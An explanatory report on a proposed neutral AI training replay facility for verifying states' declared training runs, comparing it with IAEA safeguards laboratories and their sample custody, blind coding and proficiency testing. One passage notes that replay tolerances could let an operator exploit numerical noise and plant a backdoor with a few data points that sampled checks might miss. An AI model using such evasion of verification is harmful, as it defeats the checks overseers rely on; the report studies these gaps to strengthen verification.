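# International Verification Laboratories as Models for a Neutral AI Training Replay Facility

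## What is training replay, and why might rival states want a neutral place for it?

Training replay means repeating part of an AI model's training run from its recorded inputs to see whether this reproduces the recorded result. Researchers who study arms-control-style agreements on AI propose it so that one state can check what another declares about the models it trains. The check needs a computer that both states trust, and rivals have no such computer. Several researchers therefore propose a neutral replay facility, a computing site under neutral or joint control that both states inspect. Two international organisations based in Vienna already do comparable work in the nuclear field. Laboratories of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analyse samples from nuclear plants, and the data centre of the nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) processes readings from a worldwide network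 of sensors.

### How a replay tests a declaration

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step. At each step, the computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves it slightly. The largest training runs use thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips) for months.

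Developers save checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights and everything else the computer needs to resume from that point, such as its position in the training data and the state of its random-number generators. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released a small language model with 1.6 billion weights, all its training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so that outsiders can repeat any step.

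A state that regards its models as strategic assets will not publish them, but it can publish commitments to them. A commitment is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file produces a different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file that matches an existing hash. By handing over the hash, the state commits to the file's content without revealing it.

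Suppose State A declares a training run of 1,000 segments and gives State B hashes of every checkpoint, the data in the order used, and the code and settings. The literature calls A the prover and B the verifier. Months later, B picks the segment between checkpoints 41 and 42 and asks A to show that training from the first leads to the second. The test then has three steps.

1. A produces checkpoint 41 and the data, code and settings for the segment. A computer hashes them and compares the results with the commitments. A file that is missing or does not fit its hash ends the test, and A has failed.
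2. The computer loads checkpoint 41 and repeats the training steps on the same data in the same order.
3. The computer compares the outcome with the checkpoint 42 to which A committed.

If A trained on data it left out of the record, or ran more steps than it declared, the replay should not reproduce checkpoint 42. A cannot change the record after hearing B's question, because the changed record would not match the existing hashes.

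Replaying one of the 1,000 segments takes roughly a thousandth of the original run's computation, so B would replay only a sample. If A had falsified ten segments and B replayed 100 at random, B would hit at least one false segment about 65 percent of the time. If A had falsified only one, B would miss it nine times in ten. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argues that such odds can still deter a state that wants to cheat unnoticed, because one detection would ruin the attempt. This argument holds for violations that leave traces in many segments, but it is weaker for a violation that fits into one.

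Replay also leaves two gaps that other checks must close. Checkpoint 0 needs its own test, since A could start the declared run from weights it had already trained in secret. Even a perfect replay would also not reveal a second run that A never declared. Replay mainly serves the first of the two verification jobs described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025): confirming that declared uses of computing power are what the prover says they are, and confirming that there are no undeclared ones.

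### Shavit's proposal and its successors

The idea of replay as a treaty instrument goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Computer scientists had already worked on "proof-of-learning", in which a trainer uses saved checkpoints to show that it did the work of training a model. Shavit designed a monitoring system for states around a variant of it. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a training record detailed enough to account for any such snapshot. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could amass a large unregistered stock.

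An inspector who retrieved a snapshot could ask which declared run it came from and replay pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from that run. Shavit proposed running the replays on a "trusted cluster", a group of machines with no connection to outside networks. Replay alone cannot find undeclared runs, so the proposal also relies on the snapshots and the chip tracking.

Later reports kept replay but built different verification schemes around it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) made it part of "compute accounting". A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs some of the entries. The operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues paired re-running with power meters and other sensors, which would show whether the declared work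 accounts for all the work the chips did. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also recommends re-running a fraction of logged activity on mutually trusted hardware.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are less enthusiastic about Shavit's firmware. They expect that new functions inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, and that a rival would struggle to confirm that these functions serve no hidden purpose. They think devices outside the chip, for example in the network equipment, could be deployed sooner.

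For rival states, all of this is still at the design stage. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expected a determined state to get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances substantially. *OPEN-1B* shows that exact replay works for a small model whose makers want outsiders to see everything, but a state's most advanced model is larger and its makers don't want outsiders to see everything.

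### Why the same training can give different numbers

Step 3 of the example assumes that an honest replay reproduces checkpoint 42. On ordinary AI hardware, rounding may prevent an exact match. Computers handle most of the numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot represent, so it is rounded to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

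An accelerator splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the partial sums in different patterns. Their matrix multiplication circuits also differ in how many digits they carry internally and how they cut off the rest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists four generations of Nvidia chips in which researchers have observed such differences, none of them officially documented. Badash and colleagues give an example in which two short lists of numbers are multiplied and the exact answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.0020, while an Nvidia L40S returns 0.

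Each training step builds on the result of the previous one, so small discrepancies can grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava et al., 2024) reports that two models trained on different types of GPU can end up with different weights even when the data order and random seed are the same. An honest prover could therefore fail a test that requires the weights to match exactly.

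The verifier could accept near misses. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), define how near. Write $W_{41}$ and $W_{42}$ for the declared checkpoints and $\hat{W}_{42}$ for the replayed one. The reproduction error is the distance between the replayed and the declared checkpoint, divided by the distance that the weights travelled over the segment, so roughly

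$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_{42} - W_{42} \rVert}{\lVert W_{42} - W_{41} \rVert}.$$

A segment counts as reproducible if this ratio stays below a threshold ε, except with a small probability δ that allows for hardware noise.

A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences also leaves some room for cheating. Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious operator might exploit the numerical noise. Donaghy and colleagues add that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and that probabilistic checks could miss it. How much this matters depends on the rule being checked. A fairly loose tolerance would probably still expose a state that trained for twice as many steps as it declared, but it might miss a few dozen doctored documents.

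Matched hardware, meaning accelerators of the same model and arrangement as in the original run, avoids much of the trouble. The arrangement matters because the number of chips affects how the system splits its sums and, with ordinary software, the order in which the data arrive. If both runs use software settings that fix the order of operations, their results can be identical to the last bit, and comparing two hashes is enough to check the replay. Donaghy's and Badash's groups both offer ways to get identical results on different hardware, but neither covers Huawei's chips. To replay a frontier run trained under today's practice, a site would probably need some chips of the same model that the prover used.

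### The trust problem

If the replay takes place on A's own computers, they could already hold checkpoint 42 and return it without doing any training, so B would learn nothing from a matching hash. If it takes place on B's computers, B receives a checkpoint, a stretch of training data and the training code, and A cannot take them back. B could then copy the model at that stage and continue training it.

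Cankaya's paper assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is another such alliance trying to steal weights, code and data. Neither side could rely on chips supplied by the other. Researchers have shown that a chip can be sabotaged during manufacture without adding circuits or changing its layout, which makes the sabotage hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

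Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which lets agreed code run on private data and releases only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* raises the same concern about attackers with a state's resources.

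Harack and colleagues therefore propose a separate site, a "neutral mutually verified data center" that the parties build, maintain and secure together. Sensitive computations run there without either party having access to the data. In the example, A would bring the files for the segment to this site, the site's machines would check them against the hashes and repeat the training, and B would receive only the verdict. The site could also protect B's secrets, such as the questions in a test of whether a model can help to build biological weapons. Those questions may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that knows them in advance can train its model to pass.

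Some supporters of replay do not favour a neutral site. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list small trusted clusters among the things that still need to be built. Cankaya would keep confidential data on the prover's premises, even if encrypted, and run the replay in the prover's data centre on several small isolated clusters that must agree before any result gets out.

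Nobody has yet built a neutral replay facility, so there is no direct evidence on whether rival governments would accept its verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from institutions that already analyse sensitive material or data for states that distrust one another, such as the IAEA's laboratories and the CTBTO's data centre. They have had to settle questions that a replay facility would also face: who owns the instruments, who employs the analysts, how evidence arrives intact, and who may say that a state has broken its commitments.

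### Where politics stands in late 2026

The consent of the United States and China would matter most, and their leaders met three times in 2026. After the May meeting in Beijing, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported no signed agreement on AI. The Washington summit on September 25 produced slightly more. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, says the two sides decided to continue an AI dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, and quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as seeing "no specific new AI developments". CBS News gave the same result a more positive headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

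Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

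None of these outcomes is known to limit AI training or to oblige either state to declare a training run, and no international agreement requires replay. The talks also left the dispute over chip exports unresolved. Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reported, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes. This directly affects a replay site, because a facility with matched hardware would have to hold the American chips that those controls cover in a place where Chinese inspectors could examine them.

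## Who owns, staffs and pays for the IAEA's laboratories and their partners?

The IAEA's safeguards are checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The agency had 180 member states and 2,562 staff at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its inspectors bring back samples from the plants they visit. The IAEA analyses some of these samples in its two laboratories at Seibersdorf, south-east of Vienna, and sends the others to member states' laboratories. The planners of a replay facility would face the same choice between owning and borrowing equipment.

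### What the two Seibersdorf laboratories measure

The Nuclear Material Laboratory helps check states' accounts of their nuclear material. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium records how much it receives, holds and ships, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors take small samples of the material, such as a fuel pellet. The laboratory measures how much uranium or plutonium each sample contains and the proportions of its isotopes, which are variants of an element that differ in mass. These proportions matter because uranium for a weapon must contain a far higher share of uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel does.

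The Environmental Sample Laboratory looks for traces of material and activities missing from the accounts. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant with pieces of cloth, called swipes, and the dust they collect can reveal past work. Bulk analysis measures all the uranium and plutonium on a swipe together to get an average. Particle analysis measures single particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A handful of highly enriched particles among thousands of ordinary ones would hardly change the average, but particle analysis could find them. According to the IAEA, the laboratory's most sensitive mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass, can identify a particle 100 times smaller than the width of a hair.

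Such instruments are expensive and wear out. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan that lists the help the IAEA needs from member states, put the replacement value of the Environmental Sample Laboratory's equipment at about €10 million. The IAEA intended to replace one mass spectrometer for €500,000 and was still seeking €850,000 to replace another.

### Austrian ground, international staff

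The IAEA owns the laboratories, but they are in Austria, which could in principle interfere with them. The headquarters agreement that the IAEA and Austria signed in 1957 limits this risk by putting the IAEA's premises under its control. Austrian officials may enter on official business only with the consent of the IAEA's Director General, though Austrian law otherwise applies there. *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) describes a new security enclosure and main gate that give the Seibersdorf site independent security control.

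The IAEA's analysts are international civil servants. The organisation's founding treaty, its Statute, forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government, or to disclose confidential information they learn on the job. Member states promise in return not to try to influence them.

Member states also lend the IAEA specialists, called "cost-free experts", and pay for them. The 2022–2023 plan lists these experts among the kinds of support that both laboratories need most. They give the IAEA skills that its own budget would not cover. The arrangement probably also favours states with large nuclear industries, since they have the most specialists to lend.

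### From a hotel basement to a €77 million modernisation

The IAEA opened its first laboratory in 1959 in the basement of Vienna's former Grand Hotel, then its headquarters. According to Krippl's *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Laboratories Seibersdorf and Vienna*, a handful of scientists ran a small physics and chemistry laboratory there, with an electronics workshop. In 1962 they moved to a site in Seibersdorf next to the Austrian Nuclear Research Centre. At first they mainly prepared radioactive sources and determined radiation doses. Safeguards analysis came later and eventually got its own Safeguards Analytical Laboratory in a building from the 1970s. The IAEA added environmental sampling in 1996.

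In 2009 the IAEA set up a project to replace its 1970s laboratory and enlarge the one for environmental samples. The extension, with room for a large new mass spectrometer, was ready in 2011. Construction of the new Nuclear Material Laboratory finished in 2013, and the staff moved in over two years without interrupting sample analysis. Kuno and colleagues report that when the project ended in December 2015, it was the largest capital investment in the IAEA's history at that point.

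It cost €77.16 million. Eighteen member states, roughly a tenth of the membership, voluntarily gave €56.08 million of this (73 percent). The IAEA expected the new building to raise its capacity for nuclear material samples by more than half. It also reported that analysis times had fallen from 55 to 35 days for plutonium and from 20 to 15 days for uranium.

Seibersdorf also houses eight laboratories that work on food, health and the environment. Fifty-two member states contributed to the last phase of their modernisation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. These laboratories, which provide services to states, found more donors than those that check on states, although the two appeals were years apart.

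### Compulsory and voluntary money

All member states must contribute to the IAEA's regular budget, which came to €431.59 million in 2024 for all its work. The organisation spent another €149.89 million from voluntary contributions, about a quarter of the combined total. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for core safeguards work such as inspections, while improvements to safeguards increasingly depend on voluntary funding and in-kind contributions. The IAEA is now asking donors for steadier funding of specific areas, including the laboratories. It is also exploring a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies.

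Voluntary funding gives donors some influence over which improvements happen. The IAEA writes a proposal for each task, and each state with a support programme decides whether to accept it. The United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory manages Britain's programme for the government. According to its paper *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, Britain compares every proposal with its own capabilities and priorities before deciding. A donor can therefore decline to fund a task, but it cannot add one by itself.

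Losing a funder would be a greater danger to a replay facility with only a few member states. The IAEA can turn to other donors if it loses one, but if the United States and China each paid half the cost of a replay site, either could close it by withholding its share.

### The partner laboratories

The IAEA's partners form its Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL). In August 2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The countries are Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

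The list includes all five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and some of their laboratories also work on weapons. The 2022–2023 plan lists Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and a technical centre of the US Air Force. It also lists the China Institute of Atomic Energy, France's atomic energy commission and two Russian laboratories. All of them analysed environmental samples for the IAEA.

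American, Chinese and Russian laboratories work in one system under one set of quality rules, but this is only a partial precedent for a replay facility because the five nuclear powers are seldom the ones under suspicion. The treaty obliges the other member states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five accept them voluntarily and only on material they choose to offer. The American and Chinese laboratories therefore mostly analyse samples from third countries, whereas under an agreement on AI training the two governments would be checking each other.

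Member states operate and pay for the partner laboratories, and the IAEA gets their services at nominal cost (Kuno, Vogt and colleagues, *Accomplishing the Mission*, 2018). The analysts work for national institutes, ministries or contractors, not as international civil servants. For example, a private company, Battelle Savannah River Alliance, runs the Savannah River National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy.

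UKNNL (2026) reports that Britain has two laboratories in the network, UKNNL's at Preston and AWE's at Aldermaston. Britain's energy ministry funds their work for the IAEA through the national support programme, which provided more than £5 million in money and services for over 35 tasks from April 2021 to March 2024. Sample analysis accounts for only part of that sum, which also covers training courses for inspectors, satellite images and three cost-free experts.

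### Who analyses which samples

The IAEA rarely sends nuclear material samples to outside laboratories. At the time of the 2022–2023 plan, its Nuclear Material Laboratory did all the analyses for checking states' accounts. Three outside laboratories, in France, in the United States and at the European Commission's research centre in Karlsruhe, could do the same work. They served as a backup in case Seibersdorf temporarily could not operate, and they helped with quality assurance. A Hungarian partner institute analyses heavy water, which some reactors use, and several partner laboratories help identify unusual materials.

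Partner laboratories analyse most environmental samples. Seibersdorf has capacity for no more than 20 percent of them, according to Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, a paper by three IAEA officials for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management. The number of these samples had risen within a decade from about 300 to about 600 a year, so Seibersdorf could handle at most about 120, and partners had to analyse the other 480 or so.

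The network has hardly grown in comparison, from 23 laboratories in 2018 to 26 in 2025. Balsley and colleagues found that an environmental sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because the partners could not handle more samples. In January 2026 the IAEA still counted extra capacity for environmental samples among its 17 most urgent needs for outside support.

Scarce instruments and specialists explain better than sensitivity how the IAEA divides work between its own laboratories and its partners'. Swipes are the agency's main laboratory tool for finding activities that a state has concealed, a more serious suspicion than an error in the state's accounts, yet about four fifths of them go to government-owned laboratories.

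The IAEA makes up for this by controlling the steps before and after the measurement. Its coordination section at Seibersdorf chooses the laboratory, anonymizes the sample before sending it and tracks it until the result comes back. The partner reports its measurements, and IAEA staff in Vienna interpret them. UKNNL points out that using several laboratories also allows cross-checks, which matter because the methods are so sensitive that contamination from another source could produce a false finding.

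The IAEA thus owns its core laboratories and uses its partners' laboratories for the rest of the work, under its own quality control. If every partner withdrew, it could still check states' accounts, but it would lose most of its capacity to search for undeclared activities. A replay facility could copy this arrangement only in part. A laboratory learns little from an anonymous swipe, but a computing centre that receives a frontier model's checkpoint holds what the prover wants to protect, even if the checkpoint is unlabelled.

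The IAEA also jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan, an arrangement between owning a laboratory and borrowing one. The laboratory analyses nuclear material samples from the site, where Japan has built a large reprocessing plant, without first shipping them to Austria. Cankaya's proposal for small clusters inside the prover's data centre is the closest to this arrangement among the proposals for replay.

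### How a laboratory qualifies, and stays qualified

A new partner typically needs two to five years to qualify. The 2022–2023 plan named candidates in Argentina, Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands. By August 2025, only Canada of these four had appeared on the IAEA's list of countries.

The central test is a comparison round, which the IAEA calls a round robin. The IAEA sends portions of the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with the value it has assigned to that material. Partner laboratories, candidates and even nuclear plant operators' laboratories take part. *NWAL Validation report for U Assay by Potentiometric Titration* (Morales-Arteaga and Thomas, 2022) describes how the Savannah River laboratory took part in the 2019 round. The laboratory had already qualified for measuring isotopes and wanted to add methods that measure the total amount of uranium and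 plutonium.

In November 2018 the laboratory received a uranium pellet and three vials with a dried mixture of uranium and plutonium. It measured the uranium in the pellet in two independent ways. The first was titration, in which a chemist adds a reagent until it has reacted with all the uranium, then calculates the amount of uranium from the amount of reagent used. The second was isotope dilution. The analysts added a known quantity of uranium-233, an isotope practically absent from the pellet, to the dissolved sample and let it mix completely. A mass spectrometer then measured the ratio of the sample's own isotopes to the added one. If it finds 50 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-233, the sample contained 50 uranium-238 atoms for every uranium-233 atom the analysts added. Losing some of the solution after mixing doesn't change the result, because the loss removes both isotopes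 in the same proportion.

Two technicians prepared the samples separately on different days. Alongside the samples, they analysed control samples made from certified reference materials, whose composition an official body has established and guarantees. If a control result in the isotope dilution work fell outside its 95 percent confidence interval, the laboratory had to reject the samples from that batch and prepare them again. The technicians also ran blanks, which go through the same steps without any sample, to detect contamination.

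The IAEA then gave each result two scores. Write $x$ for the laboratory's result, $x_{\text{ref}}$ for the assigned value, $\sigma$ for the spread that the organisers of the round consider acceptable, and $u$ and $u_{\text{ref}}$ for the uncertainties of the two values. In their usual form, the scores are

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{x - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{u^2 + u_{\text{ref}}^2}}.$$

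The z-score shows whether the result is accurate enough for its purpose, and the zeta-score shows whether the laboratory has judged its own uncertainty realistically. A laboratory can pass the first and fail the second if its result is close to the assigned value but its reported uncertainty is much smaller than the difference. By convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory.

Savannah River found 88.17 percent uranium in the pellet by titration and 88.07 percent by isotope dilution. Across the pellet and the mixture, its z-scores lay between −0.96 and 0.60 and its zeta-scores between −0.75 and 1.03, and the IAEA accepted them. The operators of a replay facility would need similar rounds to set the tolerance ε for honest differences between machines. They could have several sites replay the same harmless segment and measure how far the results spread.

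Partner laboratories have to keep taking part in the proficiency-test rounds to stay qualified. From 28 to 31 October 2025, specialists from laboratories around the world met at the IAEA's headquarters to discuss the 2024 Nuclear Material Round Robin. Laboratories from Argentina and Brazil took part through ABACC, the two countries' joint safeguards agency. ABACC's *Annual Technical Meeting* (2025) reports that the meeting focused on validating the proficiency tests.

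The weak spot in this system is the supply of reference materials. A control swipe has to resemble a real one and carry particles of precisely known composition, so it is slow and costly to make. The IAEA has complained of shortages. It makes some materials at Seibersdorf and gets others from the European Commission, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. It also asks member states' laboratories to verify the standards it makes for its own daily use. The IAEA therefore tests its partners partly with materials they supply. Having several suppliers reduces the risk that one state could bias the tests, and Seibersdorf has its own method to check the plutonium content of the standards it prepares.

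## How does a sample travel from an inspected plant to a laboratory result?

A measurement at Seibersdorf or a partner laboratory is evidence about a plant only if the sample came from that plant and nobody altered it on the way. The IAEA protects its samples with a chain of custody, a documented and guarded path from collection to result. Swipes and samples of declared nuclear material follow different paths. Stray dust can ruin a swipe, while the main risk with declared material is that the plant's operator hands over a sample that does not represent the rest of the material.

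### From the clean room to the plant

Technicians pack the sampling kits in a clean room at Seibersdorf, where filters keep dust out of the air and everyone enters through an air shower. They make about 1,000 kits a year, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). A kit contains cotton cloths, gloves, small plastic bags, labels, a form, a pen and a roll of aluminium foil, which the inspector spreads out as a clean work surface.

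The laboratories need this care because they can detect so little material. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, several thousand times the 2.5 million or so that the most sensitive bulk method at Seibersdorf can detect. If an inspector accidentally carried one such grain from one plant to a cloth used at the next, it could make an innocent operator look suspicious.

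Quality checks in the clean room show that the cloths carried no such material when they left it. The kit also includes "pre-inspection check samples" (Wagman, *Life cycle of a sample*) to catch dust that the inspector brings along. If the same particles turn up on a check sample and on the later swipes, the inspector or the equipment may have carried them in.

Tampering is the other danger at this stage, since anyone who had access to the cloths beforehand could plant incriminating particles on them. Inspectors keep the unused kits and the finished samples under their own control at all times, as David Donohue, then head of the clean laboratory, explained in the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). They open the sealed package only at the spot where they will take the sample.

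### Wiping and bagging

The inspector puts on clean gloves and uses a cotton cloth to wipe a surface where dust settles, such as a ledge or the top of a machine. Each cloth measures 10 by 10 centimetres, and a package holds six to ten of them, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. Inspectors can also sample soil, water and vegetation, but a kilogram of soil is harder to transport than a cloth, and they usually collect these samples at some distance from the plant, where wind and rain have diluted the traces.

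An operator who expects an inspection can clean the plant first. Stephan Vogt, who headed the Environmental Sample Laboratory, compared this to cleaning a kitchen, where some dust always remains. Thorough cleaning presumably still leaves fewer traces, and inspectors improve their chances of finding them by wiping several surfaces in different parts of the plant.

Inspectors also wipe each location several times, using a separate cloth each time, to collect duplicate samples called replicates. Two laboratories can then measure the same surface independently, which can reveal a mistake or a false report by one of them. Because bulk analysis destroys the cloth, spare replicates are also needed for any later analysis.

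Each cloth goes into its own bag, which stops dust from passing between samples. The inspector then seals all the bags and the paperwork inside a larger bag. This outer bag stays closed until it reaches the IAEA, so anyone swapping a cloth would have to break the seal or replace the whole package. The paperwork records where each sample came from, which helps prevent mix-ups between rooms or plants.

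Sampling in hot cells, the shielded chambers in which operators handle highly radioactive material, requires a different kit. Remote-controlled arms take the samples, so the inspector can watch but cannot hold the cloth. The samples then travel to the IAEA in a shielded container.

The inspector carries the finished samples to Seibersdorf or sends them by a secure transport service. By 2021 IAEA inspectors had collected swipes at more than 450 locations in 84 countries, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

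### Screening at Seibersdorf

On arrival, every swipe gets a code in place of its origin and then undergoes screening, a quick first measurement. A detector inside a lead shield ten centimetres thick counts the swipe's gamma rays for an hour to check for radioactive substances that form in reactors, such as caesium-137. A second instrument shines X-rays on the cloth for four to five hours and identifies the elements present from the energies of the X-rays that come back. It can detect as little as about 35 billionths of a gram of uranium per square centimetre and map its location on the cloth.

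Both instruments measure through the plastic, so nobody has to open the inner bag yet. Staff use the screening results to decide which detailed analyses are worth doing and whether they can ship the sample safely, and to keep strongly radioactive swipes away from faint ones. Samples that already exceed the radiation limit for ordinary shipment bypass the clean laboratory and go to the Nuclear Material Laboratory.

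The coordination staff then distribute the swipes. Wagman counts 16 outside laboratories that had qualified for this work. Every swipe undergoes particle analysis, and many also undergo bulk analysis, often at the same time in a different laboratory. Reuters reported after a visit to Seibersdorf that partner laboratories also double-check duplicate samples.

### What the analysts do not know

The label on a coded sample does not show the country or place of collection. For nuclear material, analysts receive a container with a bar code and a list of measurements to make (IAEA, 2012). This applies to analysts at the IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf and at partner laboratories.

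Blind coding guards first against unintentional bias, because particle analysis requires judgement. In one method, the analyst spreads the particles on a plastic film and exposes it to neutrons in a reactor. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 atoms split and leave tiny tracks of damage in the film. The analyst examines the tracks under a microscope, chooses which particles to measure more closely and picks them out one by one. Someone who knew that the swipe came from a country under suspicion might search longer, or see a doubtful track as real.

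Coding also makes it harder for a laboratory to serve its government's interests. A government might want its laboratory to protect an ally by hiding traces of highly enriched uranium. Because the laboratory doesn't know which swipes come from the ally, it would have to hide such traces in all of them. But the deliveries also include control samples that look like any other sample to the laboratory. Some are blank, and others are "spiked" with a material the IAEA knows. A laboratory that hid every trace of highly enriched uranium would therefore also fail to report it in the spiked controls.

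The blank controls help catch the opposite fraud, in which a laboratory invents a finding. If one in ten of the clean samples were a blank control and a laboratory falsely reported enriched uranium on 20 clean samples chosen at random, it would pick at least one control about 88 percent of the time. If it invented only one finding, it would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding the controls. The replicate in another laboratory protects better against a single invented finding, provided the two laboratories don't belong to the same government or to close allies.

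A laboratory may still guess where a sample comes from. After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts found uranium in Iraqi samples that could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method no country was then known to use. A similarly unusual mixture today could point to a particular programme, as could a batch that arrived shortly after news of an inspection. A correct guess would help a laboratory that wanted to leak or falsify a result, although a falsified result would still have to agree with the replicate.

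States also have to trust the IAEA staff who assign the codes, because those staff can link each sample to its origin. Coding lets American, Chinese and Russian laboratories work in the same network without trusting one another, but only because all three governments accept the IAEA in this role.

### Measurement, evaluation and storage

For bulk analysis, a laboratory burns the cloth in a furnace at 600 °C for four hours and dissolves the ash in very pure nitric acid. It archives part of the solution. Chemists separate the uranium and plutonium from the remainder and measure them by isotope dilution, as the Savannah River laboratory did with its test pellet.

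Particle analysis can examine thousands of particles at once. In secondary ion mass spectrometry, a beam knocks charged atoms out of the particles, and the instrument makes one image from the uranium-235 and another from the uranium-238. Each particle appears as a bright spot, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment.

The laboratories upload their results to a secure database, and IAEA evaluators compare them with the state's declarations. Unlike the laboratory analysts, the evaluators need to know where each sample came from, because a particle that is normal in one plant may be inexplicable in another. Groups of inspectors, analysts and other specialists combine the evaluation with everything else the IAEA knows about the state.

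The archive protects against mistakes that nobody notices until later. When a result does not fit the declaration, the IAEA can ask the laboratory to check its work, analyse archived material or send inspectors for new samples, as Donohue described. The operator has had no chance to clean the archived material, but it helps only if the original sampling was sound. If an inspector contaminated all the replicates in the plant, the archived ones would be contaminated too.

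### A sample of declared material

Samples of declared nuclear material sent to Seibersdorf are larger, from a speck to several grams, and the IAEA knows beforehand what it should find in them. About 600 arrive in a typical year, according to the IAEA's *Revealing Facts Through Science for Nuclear Verification*.

Inspectors can discover a missing barrel by counting, and portable radiation detectors can show that a large part of a barrel's content is gone, but detecting small, repeated thefts requires a laboratory. For example, an operator might have 50 barrels, each holding 300 kilograms of uranium oxide powder that is 88 percent uranium. If the operator replaces 1.7 kilograms of the powder in each barrel with the same weight of a harmless filler, each barrel still weighs 300 kilograms, but its contents are now only about 87.5 percent uranium. The operator gains 1.5 kilograms of uranium per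 barrel, or 75 kilograms in total.

A portable detector that is accurate to a few percent would miss this. Titration in the laboratory, with an uncertainty of around 0.1 percent, would reveal it if the sample truly represented the barrel. The procedure in the plant has to make sure of that:

1. The inspector selects a container at random and checks its weight. Random selection makes it risky for the operator to prepare a few honest barrels for the inspection.
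2. Plant staff draw samples of about a gram while the inspector watches. The IAEA has agreed the method with the operator and the state in advance, so neither can later dismiss the result because of the way the inspector had the sample taken.
3. The sample goes onto a scale in the plant and again onto one at Seibersdorf. A difference would point to a loss, a leak or a swap.
4. A working paper records the weights and the composition that the operator declares. The operator cannot adjust these figures after learning the IAEA's result.
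5. The staff prepare the sample so that it does not change chemically on the journey, put it into a bottle that the IAEA has tested for that material, and seal it. Powder that absorbed moisture on the way, for example, would contain a lower percentage of uranium on arrival.

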